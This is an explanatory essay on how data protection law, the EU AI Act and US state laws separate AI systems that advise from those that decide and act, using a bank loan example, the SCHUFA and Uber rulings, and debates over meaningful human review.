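# How regulation separates AI that advises from AI that acts

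## Advice, decision and execution

Many laws and policies treat an artificial intelligence (AI) system that advises a person differently from one that acts by itself, usually regulating the first more lightly. EU data protection law restricts certain decisions that software makes alone. US medical device law excludes some software that gives doctors recommendations whose basis they can review. Financial rules, military policy on autonomous weapons and the EU's AI Act draw similar distinctions. Lawmakers also often directly require a person to take part. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a collection of more than forty policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government decisions.

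In practice, there are several small steps between advice and action. Suppose someone applies to a bank for a small loan of 5,000 euros. The bank's software might only display the file (income, debts, past repayments) and leave the rest to a clerk. It might add a score, such as 41 out of 100 for the chance of repayment. It might recommend refusal, which the clerk then accepts or rejects. The bank could also set it to refuse unless a clerk objects within a minute, or to refuse by itself.

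A *recommendation* proposes a judgment or course of action to a person and has no effect until someone adopts it. A *decision* settles what will happen in the case, whoever or whatever makes it. *Execution* puts the decision into effect, which here means closing the application and sending the letter. *Decision support* is software that informs or recommends while a person decides, for example by displaying the file, scoring it or recommending refusal. In *autonomous execution*, software decides and carries out the decision without a person approving that case, as when it refuses an application by itself. The *reviewer* is the clerk who must approve, change or reject a recommendation.

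The one-minute version is hard to classify under these definitions. If the clerk doesn't object, the refusal goes out without anyone having approved it, which looks like autonomous execution that a person can stop. But the clerk could be given a day instead of a minute, and a clerk with a day to review four cases may read them more carefully than a reviewer who has to approve 300 recommendations by evening.

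The other boundaries are no firmer. If the bank's handbook tells clerks to refuse anyone who scores below 50, then a score of 41 is in effect a recommendation to refuse. If a clerk who departs from a recommendation must write a memo and find a manager to sign it, the recommendation is already partly the decision. Even the plain display depends on earlier choices about which facts to show. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes this point about decision support in general. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that by the time a suggestion reaches the screen, the software has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them.

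The five versions differ least in execution, since a computer probably sends the letter in all of them. They differ more in what must happen first, which may be a clerk's own judgment, a clerk's approval, a minute without an objection, or nothing.

### Levels and stages of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how people remotely control undersea vehicles and the manipulators and sensors on them. No machine could then do this work unaided, so the report sets out ten ways of sharing a task between an operator and a computer. Most later writers reproduce a condensed list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints that list. The table paraphrases it and adds the loan system.

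| Level | What the computer does | In the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | The clerk works from the file |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Shows "lend", "lend less" and "refuse" |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows only "lend less" and "refuse" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Sends the refusal once the clerk approves |
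| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Refuses unless the clerk objects within a minute |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Refuses, then notifies the clerk |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Refuses; the clerk can look the case up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects the case for notice | Refuses; the clerk sees only the cases it flags |
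| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Refuses; no clerk ever sees the case |

The score is neither an option nor an action, so a scale of options and actions has no row for it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens filled this gap by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The bank might let software collect the credit records, compute the score and send the letters, but leave the choice to a clerk. A person would then formally make the decision, although three of the four stages would run without human help.

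Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, likened advisory computers to an organisation's research staff and computers that control equipment to its command staff. He added that the two roles are not clearly separate in either organisations or computers. The first advisory systems were used for work that could wait, such as medical diagnosis and geological prospecting, but engineers were by then planning them for nuclear power plants, where an operator may have so little time to accept or reject advice that it is hard to tell from an instruction.

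The ten levels have been in use for a long time, perhaps longer than they should have been. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table covered three pages and that its title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step". The table also listed separate functions for the person and the computer (requesting options, getting them, selecting, approving, starting, reporting back), which the short list combines. The levels are also not strictly ordered. Offering options ranks below choosing one, but if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are, Johnson and colleagues doubt that the computer has less power than if it chose one itself. A clerk who never sees "lend" on the screen is in that position at level 3.

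Whether a system counts as advising or acting also depends largely on how its task is described. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, which is fully automatic if the task is to move the car to the right floor. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger still does most of the deciding. A bank can similarly present its software as advising, because a clerk decides on the applications that reach the clerk's desk, or as acting, because the software may well determine which applications get there.

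Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the single scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that it treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control, although a good design can have a great deal of both automation and control. The loan software might refuse applications by itself but let a clerk set its criteria, halt a batch and reopen any case with a keystroke. That clerk could have more say over who gets a loan than a reviewer who approves recommendations one at a time under a quota. A regulator can therefore learn little from a system's level about how much control a person has over the results.

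### In the loop and on the loop

Lawyers and policymakers more often speak of loops. As the terms are usually used, a *human in the loop* takes part in each decision, typically by approving it before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* watches the system work and can step in. With a human *off the loop*, the system runs without human involvement or oversight. The clerk who must accept or reject a recommended refusal is in the loop, while the clerk who has one minute to object is on the loop.

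Writers disagree, though, about who counts as "in" the loop. Crootof and colleagues include anyone who can intervene in a particular decision, whether or not they are good at the job, so the clerk with one minute counts. Other writers exclude anyone who merely approves whatever the machine produces. Crootof and colleagues chose the weaker definition because they found that laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do what lawmakers expect of them.

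Human-in-the-loop arrangements can also fail in different ways. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies these failures and finds that many are outside the human's control, and that UK and EU law focuses on certain arrangements that may not produce the results lawmakers want. The EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, likewise holds that the effect of oversight depends heavily on its design and the circumstances in which people carry it out.

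### Why a law might treat advice more lightly

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a human in the loop might serve. Some, such as keeping people employed, have little to do with the quality of decisions. Five reasons are relevant to whether advice should be regulated more lightly than action.

The most obvious reason to have a person review a system's output before it takes effect is that the person can catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent them questionnaires, charged them and, if no answer came, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found an error rate of 93 percent in these cases and 44 percent in cases a person had reviewed. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap, and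 44 percent is still a high error rate. But the comparison suggests that review can remove many mistakes. A person can also notice facts the system had no way of knowing. For example, an estimate of surgical risk may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor who knows that the patient refuses them can correct for it. Review catches errors only if the person actually examines the case.

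A person can also be held responsible for the result. When a doctor adopts a wrong diagnosis from an algorithm, a court is currently more likely to hold the doctor liable than the developer. This liability does not depend on whether the person checked the result, since a court can blame a clerk who never opened the file. Crootof and colleagues think responsibility is legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the person becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", which absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the people who designed or bought it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* calls this scapegoating. Accountability may still help, because someone who expects blame has a motive to check, though it gives them no extra time to do so.

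Requiring a person to act also limits the damage, because people act slowly and on few cases. Crootof and colleagues mention high-frequency trading, where a regulator could slow the market by requiring human approval of each trade. If the loan software has a fault and a clerk can approve 200 refusals a day, the fault can harm at most 200 applicants per clerk before the next morning. This limit holds even if the clerk pays no attention, provided that each case needs a separate act. A button that approves a whole page of cases weakens the limit. The one-minute version removes it, because every refusal goes through if the clerk says nothing, however fast the software produces them.

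People affected by a decision may want someone to appeal to. Human staff can hear an applicant's side and give reasons, and some European writers think dignity requires that a machine not settle important questions about a person's life. But an appeal does not require a human check of every case. *How AI Can Learn From the Law*, a journal article from the business school INSEAD, proposes that experts review algorithmic judgments only on appeal. EU rules for online platforms already work in a similar way. Software may make the first decision to remove a post, with qualified staff involved afterwards, as the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2025) describes. The check on appeal has to be real, but a bank whose software refuses applicants by itself could offer that too, so the wish for an appeal is a weaker reason to limit software to advice than it first seems. Appeals also don't help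 people who never learn that there is something to contest, as when MIDAS sent many of its questionnaires to mailboxes that nobody was reading.

The last reason is that the person who receives the advice may already be regulated. Only certain licensed professionals may write prescriptions, so software that recommends a prescription drug needs one of them to prescribe it. A lawmaker could reasonably conclude that the doctor's training, licence and duty of care already protect the patient, and that strict rules for the software would add little. But these safeguards protect the patient from a bad recommendation only if the doctor uses their own judgment to check it, and holding a licence does not ensure that they will. The reason also does not apply in every field, since a loan clerk, for example, may not hold a licence.

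### When the person does not check

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough checking, or to miss problems it does not flag. *Rubber-stamping* is routinely approving recommendations without examining the individual case. They often occur together, but a clerk with 300 files and too little time to review them may rubber-stamp the software's refusals even if they distrust it.

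Experiments have found automation bias even among experienced specialists. The EDPS concludes that if operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which some writers call "quasi-automation". It says that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously, though it does not say that every recommendation system is an automated decision-maker. On that view, the bank whose system recommends refusal and the bank whose system refuses by itself could deserve the same rule, depending on how heavily the clerks rely on the recommendations.

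Verfassungsblog asks whether a human's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. The same doubt applies to the distinction between advice and action. If people approve recommendations without examining them, it is unclear whether a lighter rule for advice is still justified, or what the rule should depend on if it isn't. Much depends on how a given law distinguishes advice from action, and data protection law, the EU AI Act, medical device rules, financial rules and military policy each use a different test.

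## Decisions made without meaningful human involvement: data protection law

How data protection law treats an automated system depends mainly on whether the system or a human made the decision about a person. If a clerk really decided to refuse someone, a computer can write and send the refusal without bringing the case under the strictest rules. An early version of this rule appeared in a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred public bodies and companies from using such a profile as their only basis for a decision. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended a version of the rule to the other member states, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in 2018.

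### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR doesn't define a decision, and the Court reads the word broadly. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a bank whose software refuses loans by itself is close to the standard case. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, however, and draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that software may not be making a decision if it only applies a rule set by a person. Its example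 is a shop that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. A bank that sets its software to refuse everyone who scores below 50 could make the same argument, but it would probably fail because the score is itself an evaluation of the applicant.

Legal effects include the refusal of a benefit or a visa. Similarly significant effects include losing a loan or a job opportunity, but the effect of a film recommendation is usually not significant enough to count.

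Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court treats it as a prohibition, which binds organisations even if nobody complains. An organisation may decide automatically only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

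Human review therefore has two roles in Article 22. It is a safeguard after an automated decision, but when it takes place before the decision, the article does not apply. A bank that has a clerk give final approval needs no exception and owes no safeguards, which gives it a motive to employ a clerk who does little more than approve the system's output.

### Reviewers in name only

In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful human involvement*, in this sense, is review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. The guidelines don't discuss time at length, but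 a reviewer with 300 files to finish in a day could not consider all the relevant data.

In 2019 the ICO went a little further, warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, 2019). Agreement alone isn't enough to make a decision solely automated, since a careful reviewer of a good system will also agree most of the time. Distinguishing careful reviewers from those who merely approve the system's outputs is a separate measurement problem.

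In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged Uber's process for reviewing suspected fraud. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers, three based in the UK and one in Portugal, for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, the messages Uber sent to three of them gave no specifics, and Uber told all four that the decision was final. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity. It said that staff on a risk team then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before an account was permanently closed.

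The district court had accepted this review process in 2021, but the appeal court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers. Uber had described a procedure but had not shown that its staff had any real influence on these deactivations, and adding a second reviewer does not help if neither reviewer examines the case.

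The court ruled the same day on two requests for data, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that several of the companies' processes met the test for automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and computing "fraud probability scores". The inclusion of fraud scores is striking because a score by itself doesn't remove anyone from the platform.

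The drivers mostly won information about how the systems worked. The court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold it, and in October 2023 Uber faced €584,000 in penalties for not complying, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to a later €825 million fine on Uber.

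### When a score is the decision

Uber both ran the software and closed the accounts, but in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case, one company produced a score and another refused the loan. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that estimates how likely people are to repay and passes the estimates to lenders. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

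On that account, the score was decision support. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court of Justice found that all three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA computed the score automatically. On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse credit in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected applicants. Because the score played "a determining role" in granting credit, the Court held that producing it was itself the decision.

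The Court hardly considered the bank's clerk. Under the second condition, it looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score. It considered the bank's conduct under the third, as evidence of how much the score mattered. Having a clerk read every file therefore doesn't make the score less automated, but the score could fall outside Article 22 if the clerk relies on it less.

The Court also reasoned, on practical grounds, that SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic to OQ if the score were only a preparatory step. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Two companies could then avoid explaining a decision by dividing it between them.

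The ruling did not ban credit scoring, because SCHUFA could still rely on an exception. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German statute on scoring provided one, but noted that they had serious doubts about the statute.

It remains uncertain how heavily a lender must rely on a score to be covered. The Court's answer applies where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Suppose that one bank refuses 95 percent of low scorers almost automatically, and another weighs the score against income and existing debts and refuses 60 percent. The first bank is clearly covered, but the second is a harder case. "A determining role" suggests that the score must be more than just one of several factors, while "draws strongly" could include a score that carries heavy weight without determining the outcome. Refusal rates don't settle how much a bank relied on the score, because people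 with low scores often have weak applications, and a clerk who had never seen the scores might refuse most of them too.

The test also makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) objects that it is unclear whether a score is a decision at all, and that the Court made it one through a factual finding about the lender. The same score could count as a decision if the bank receiving it follows it, but not if the bank treats it with suspicion. Yet *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, by the lawyers Boardman and Lölfing, points out that the obligation to comply falls on the credit bureau. A bureau may not know how each bank uses its scores.

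It is less certain that the ruling covers a bank that scores applicants itself. The Court referred to a third party in its answer, and the gap in explanation disappears when one company has both the score and the file. But the three conditions, as the Court treated them, do not require two companies. If the bank's handbook requires clerks to refuse anyone who scores below 50, the score still seems to play a determining role. A court might not need to rely on SCHUFA here, since it could hold that the clerk's sign-off was a token gesture.

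### Decisions made in several stages

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had described much of this difficulty two years earlier in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), which examines how Article 22 applies when a decision passes through several stages, some automated and some manual.

A process can involve people in general and still exclude them from particular cases. A bank might let its software refuse the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants and send the rest to clerks. An auditor would find plenty of human work in the process as a whole, but no person would have considered the applications refused at the first stage. An early stage can also rule out outcomes before a person sees the case, for example when a clerk's screen never shows "lend" as an option.

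Binns and Veale also ask where in such a chain the decision lies, and whether its significance depends on what could have happened to a person or only on what did. SCHUFA answers the first question for one arrangement, by locating the decision upstream, at the score. On the second, the ICO's draft guidance is cautious, advising that an organisation that cannot confidently tell which people will be significantly affected should apply the safeguards to everyone. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find readings of Article 22 that were clear, fair and consistent across realistic processes. The SCHUFA test partly supports their doubt, because it can give different answers for two banks using the same score.

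### The UK, California and Colorado

The UK has written the guidelines' idea into statute. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling.

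The Act also relaxed the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions of the old kind remain mainly for sensitive data. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected to Parliament that the change removed people's general right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying which cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

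The Act sets a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Giving a clerk one minute to object would probably be enough to take a decision outside that definition, even if the clerk never reviewed it.

The ICO's draft guidance for other organisations is far more demanding. The reviewer must be trained to understand the system, must consider the relevant data, and must be able to change the result before it reaches the person. This applies to every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement, and designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either.

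The ICO compared these standards with actual hiring. In *Meaningful human involvement*, it concludes that most of the employers it examined were using recruitment software to make solely automated decisions, although they believed the software only supported their decisions. In one case study, a manager can see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager reads the green candidates' answers but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button and had been trained to review every score. This is Binns and Veale's problem of selective automation, and under the ICO's approach the same manager can be meaningfully involved in the decision about one applicant but not in the decision about another.

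California's privacy regulator took a similar approach in rules completed in 2025. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator removed that provision, so the final rules don't cover a recommendation that such a reviewer has assessed. From 1 January 2027, businesses must give notice before using the technology. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, including one for businesses that offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

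Colorado's 2024 AI law drew the line differently, covering systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. A substantial factor included any output that assisted the decision and could alter its outcome. The law never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

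The new test is whether an output "materially influences" a consequential decision, a phrase close to one in the EU AI Act. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. This looks somewhat narrower than the old wording, which covered any output that could alter the result. But the law still covers a score that a clerk has carefully reviewed. People are told that the software played a part, and after an adverse outcome they can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

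Applied to the loan system, the four laws differ most on the score that a clerk weighs properly.

| Loan system | EU | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the file; the clerk decides | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Gives a score; the clerk weighs it with the whole file | Outside, unless the clerk draws strongly on the score | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| Recommends refusal; the clerk approves without looking | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
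| Refuses by itself | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

In the second row, a regulator in the UK or California has to find out what the clerk did. A regulator in Colorado has to find out whether the score affected the outcome, which may be easier to establish from the bank's records. But Colorado's law also covers banks whose clerks do their job well, which may be one reason its duties are fairly light.

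### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them. It would also have let organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, criticised the move away from a general prohibition.

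The proposal would have left the line between advice and automated decisions where it was. It would have loosened the rules on automated decisions, as the UK has done. That might give companies less reason to employ token reviewers, but people would lose some protection against decisions that no one had reviewed.

Member states resisted the Commission's proposed change to Article 22. A February 2026 compromise draft appears to have dropped it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU announced the governments' agreed position on the package on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament come next. Article 22 keeps its present wording for now, but the Commission's version could still return in those talks.

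## Material influence on a decision: the EU AI Act

Under data protection law, a bank can keep its loan software outside the strictest rules by having a clerk make the actual decision. The clerk's role makes much less difference under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act is largely a product safety law, and most of its duties fall on *providers*, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, rather than on *deployers*, the organisations that use them. A provider has to classify its system before selling it, and so before any clerk has used it. Classification therefore depends on the system's *intended purpose*, the use that the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

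The Act's definition of an AI system covers both advice and action. Software qualifies if it infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Software that only applies rules written by people can fall outside the definition, even if it refuses loans by itself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think SCHUFA's credit scoring system probably falls outside it too. If they are right, a score can be a decision under data protection law without coming from an AI system as the AI Act defines it.

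### Advisory systems in the high-risk class

The Act's main safety and oversight duties apply to *high-risk AI systems*. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU law already regulates, such as AI for robot-assisted surgery. The others appear in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. The Act doesn't ban these uses, but it sets requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

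Many Annex III systems only advise. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, add many more. Software that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit is high-risk. So is software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even though a case handler then investigates, because the flag can lead to a delay or suspension. A fraud flag on a loan application would usually not be high-risk, because Annex III's entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Recruitment software is high-risk if it appreciably influences who gets the job, for example by producing a shortlist, even if it doesn't determine the choice.

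The Commission says that human review has no effect on whether Annex III covers a system, because a reviewer cannot change the purpose for which the provider offers it. It also says that a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to approve its output. Human oversight is already a requirement for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if it also exempted them.

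If the software in the loan example counts as AI, it is high-risk whether it scores the applicant, recommends refusal, refuses unless the clerk objects within a minute, or refuses by itself. Software that only displays the file probably isn't high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate anyone. The loan's purpose may matter more than the clerk's role. The Commission counts ordinary loans as an essential service, but not special loans such as those for leisure or travel. Software built only for such special loans could therefore refuse a 5,000-euro holiday loan by itself without being high-risk under this entry.

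Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, then, the AI Act gives a bank little motive to employ a token reviewer.

### The four conditions for an exemption

Article 6 exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". *Material influence* is the closest the Act comes to a line between advice and action, but most advice falls on the regulated side of it. Under the Act's preamble, a system lacks material influence if it does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision made by a person or a machine.

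A provider has to show that its system meets at least one of four conditions, and arguing that the system has little influence is not enough. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For each condition, the table gives one example from the draft that meets it and one that doesn't.

| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
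|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Sorts documents into "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed piece of work | Checks a decision and offers a substantially different one |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Compares completed eligibility checks for quality control | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
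| Prepares for an assessment | Points a case handler to the relevant laws and internal guidelines | Answers legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility |

Under the first condition, software may scan visa files, put documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. Scoring or ranking the material involves a value judgement that can shape the assessment, so the task is no longer merely procedural. Under the second condition, the improvement must not change the legal or economic position of the people affected.

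The third condition allows the most influence on a decision. A comparison with past decisions may lead an official to change a completed assessment, but only after "proper" human review. The Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review that also considers what the first assessor took into account. The condition therefore depends partly on the quality of a person's review, which is unusual in this part of the Act.

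The fourth condition is the most important for decision support. Software can prepare for an assessment by supplying general information, but the Commission considers its role decisive if the provider intends it to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. This is stricter than the SCHUFA ruling, which depended on how strongly lenders drew on the score. It may be too strict for some systems, since a recommendation that reviewers reject half the time is hardly decisive. But a test based on reviewers' behaviour would be difficult to apply before the first sale, when the provider can't know how often they will reject its recommendations.

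Even a system that meets a condition stays high-risk if it performs *profiling*, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, finances or performance at work. Scoring a loan applicant is a clear example. The Commission also describes software that looks for unusual patterns in a company's hiring decisions, which might meet the third condition but loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Customs software that uses routes and container numbers to estimate whether goods break import rules is not profiling, because it assesses consignments rather than people. In practice, the exemption seems much better suited to document-handling tools than to those that evaluate people.

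### Linked systems and agents

A provider might try to use the exemption by splitting its loan software into parts. One part would extract income from payslips, another would list existing debts and a third would put the applications in order for the clerk. Some of these parts might look procedural on their own. Under the draft guidelines, if their combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the parts count as one system and lose any exemption they would have had separately.

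The same rule covers *AI agents*, which pursue a goal over several steps and use software tools to act. Suppose one agent collects an applicant's records, another checks them and a third drafts the refusal. The provider has to classify the three agents as a whole, by what they do together, even if the first only collects records.

A part of a linked system can remain exempt if it is genuinely separable and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. It is unclear how many parts would qualify. Software that turns payslips into text arguably feeds every later step, so a strict reading would exempt few parts.

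### Draft guidelines and postponed duties

Much of this could still change. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Act required the Commission to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it released the draft more than three months late. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

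The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet either. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's preamble refers to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A system that follows the official standards is presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one, on quality management, was out, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

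Older systems may remain outside the Act for longer. Under the transitional rules, as described in the draft guidelines, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### What reviewers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. A provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, choose not to use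 the system in a particular case, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

These provisions do not generally require a person to approve each case. A bank could probably satisfy Article 14 with software that refuses applicants by itself, if staff monitored it, reversed its mistakes and could stop it. Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict that bank.

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which uses software to identify people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But this rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those fields, a false match could lead to an arrest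 or a deportation. A separate rule forbids police from making a decision that has adverse legal effects based solely on a software match in recorded material.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for people's decisions. The legislators evidently didn't assume that software that only advises is safe.

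Under Article 26, a deployer such as a bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the requirement for meaningful human involvement in data protection law, although Article 26 doesn't mention time. A regulator could read "support" as including enough time for each case, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. According to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have assigned oversight.

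Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the existing governance rules in financial law. Banks must also tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, even if it only assists the clerk's decision.

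The 2026 regulation weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support this understanding.

### When people rely on a preparatory tool

Suppose a city buys software that summarises medical reports for the case handlers who decide on healthcare benefits. The European Commission gives such a tool as an example of an exempt system, because the software only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Now suppose that, a few months later, the case handlers have more files than they can manage and have stopped opening the reports. Someone may then lose a benefit because a summary left out a diagnosis.

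The Commission's second reason no longer holds in that office, but the exemption probably does, because the provider assessed the system before selling it and the intended purpose has not changed. The Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers only use outside the intended purpose, and Article 14 requires oversight to guard against such misuse only in systems that are already high-risk.

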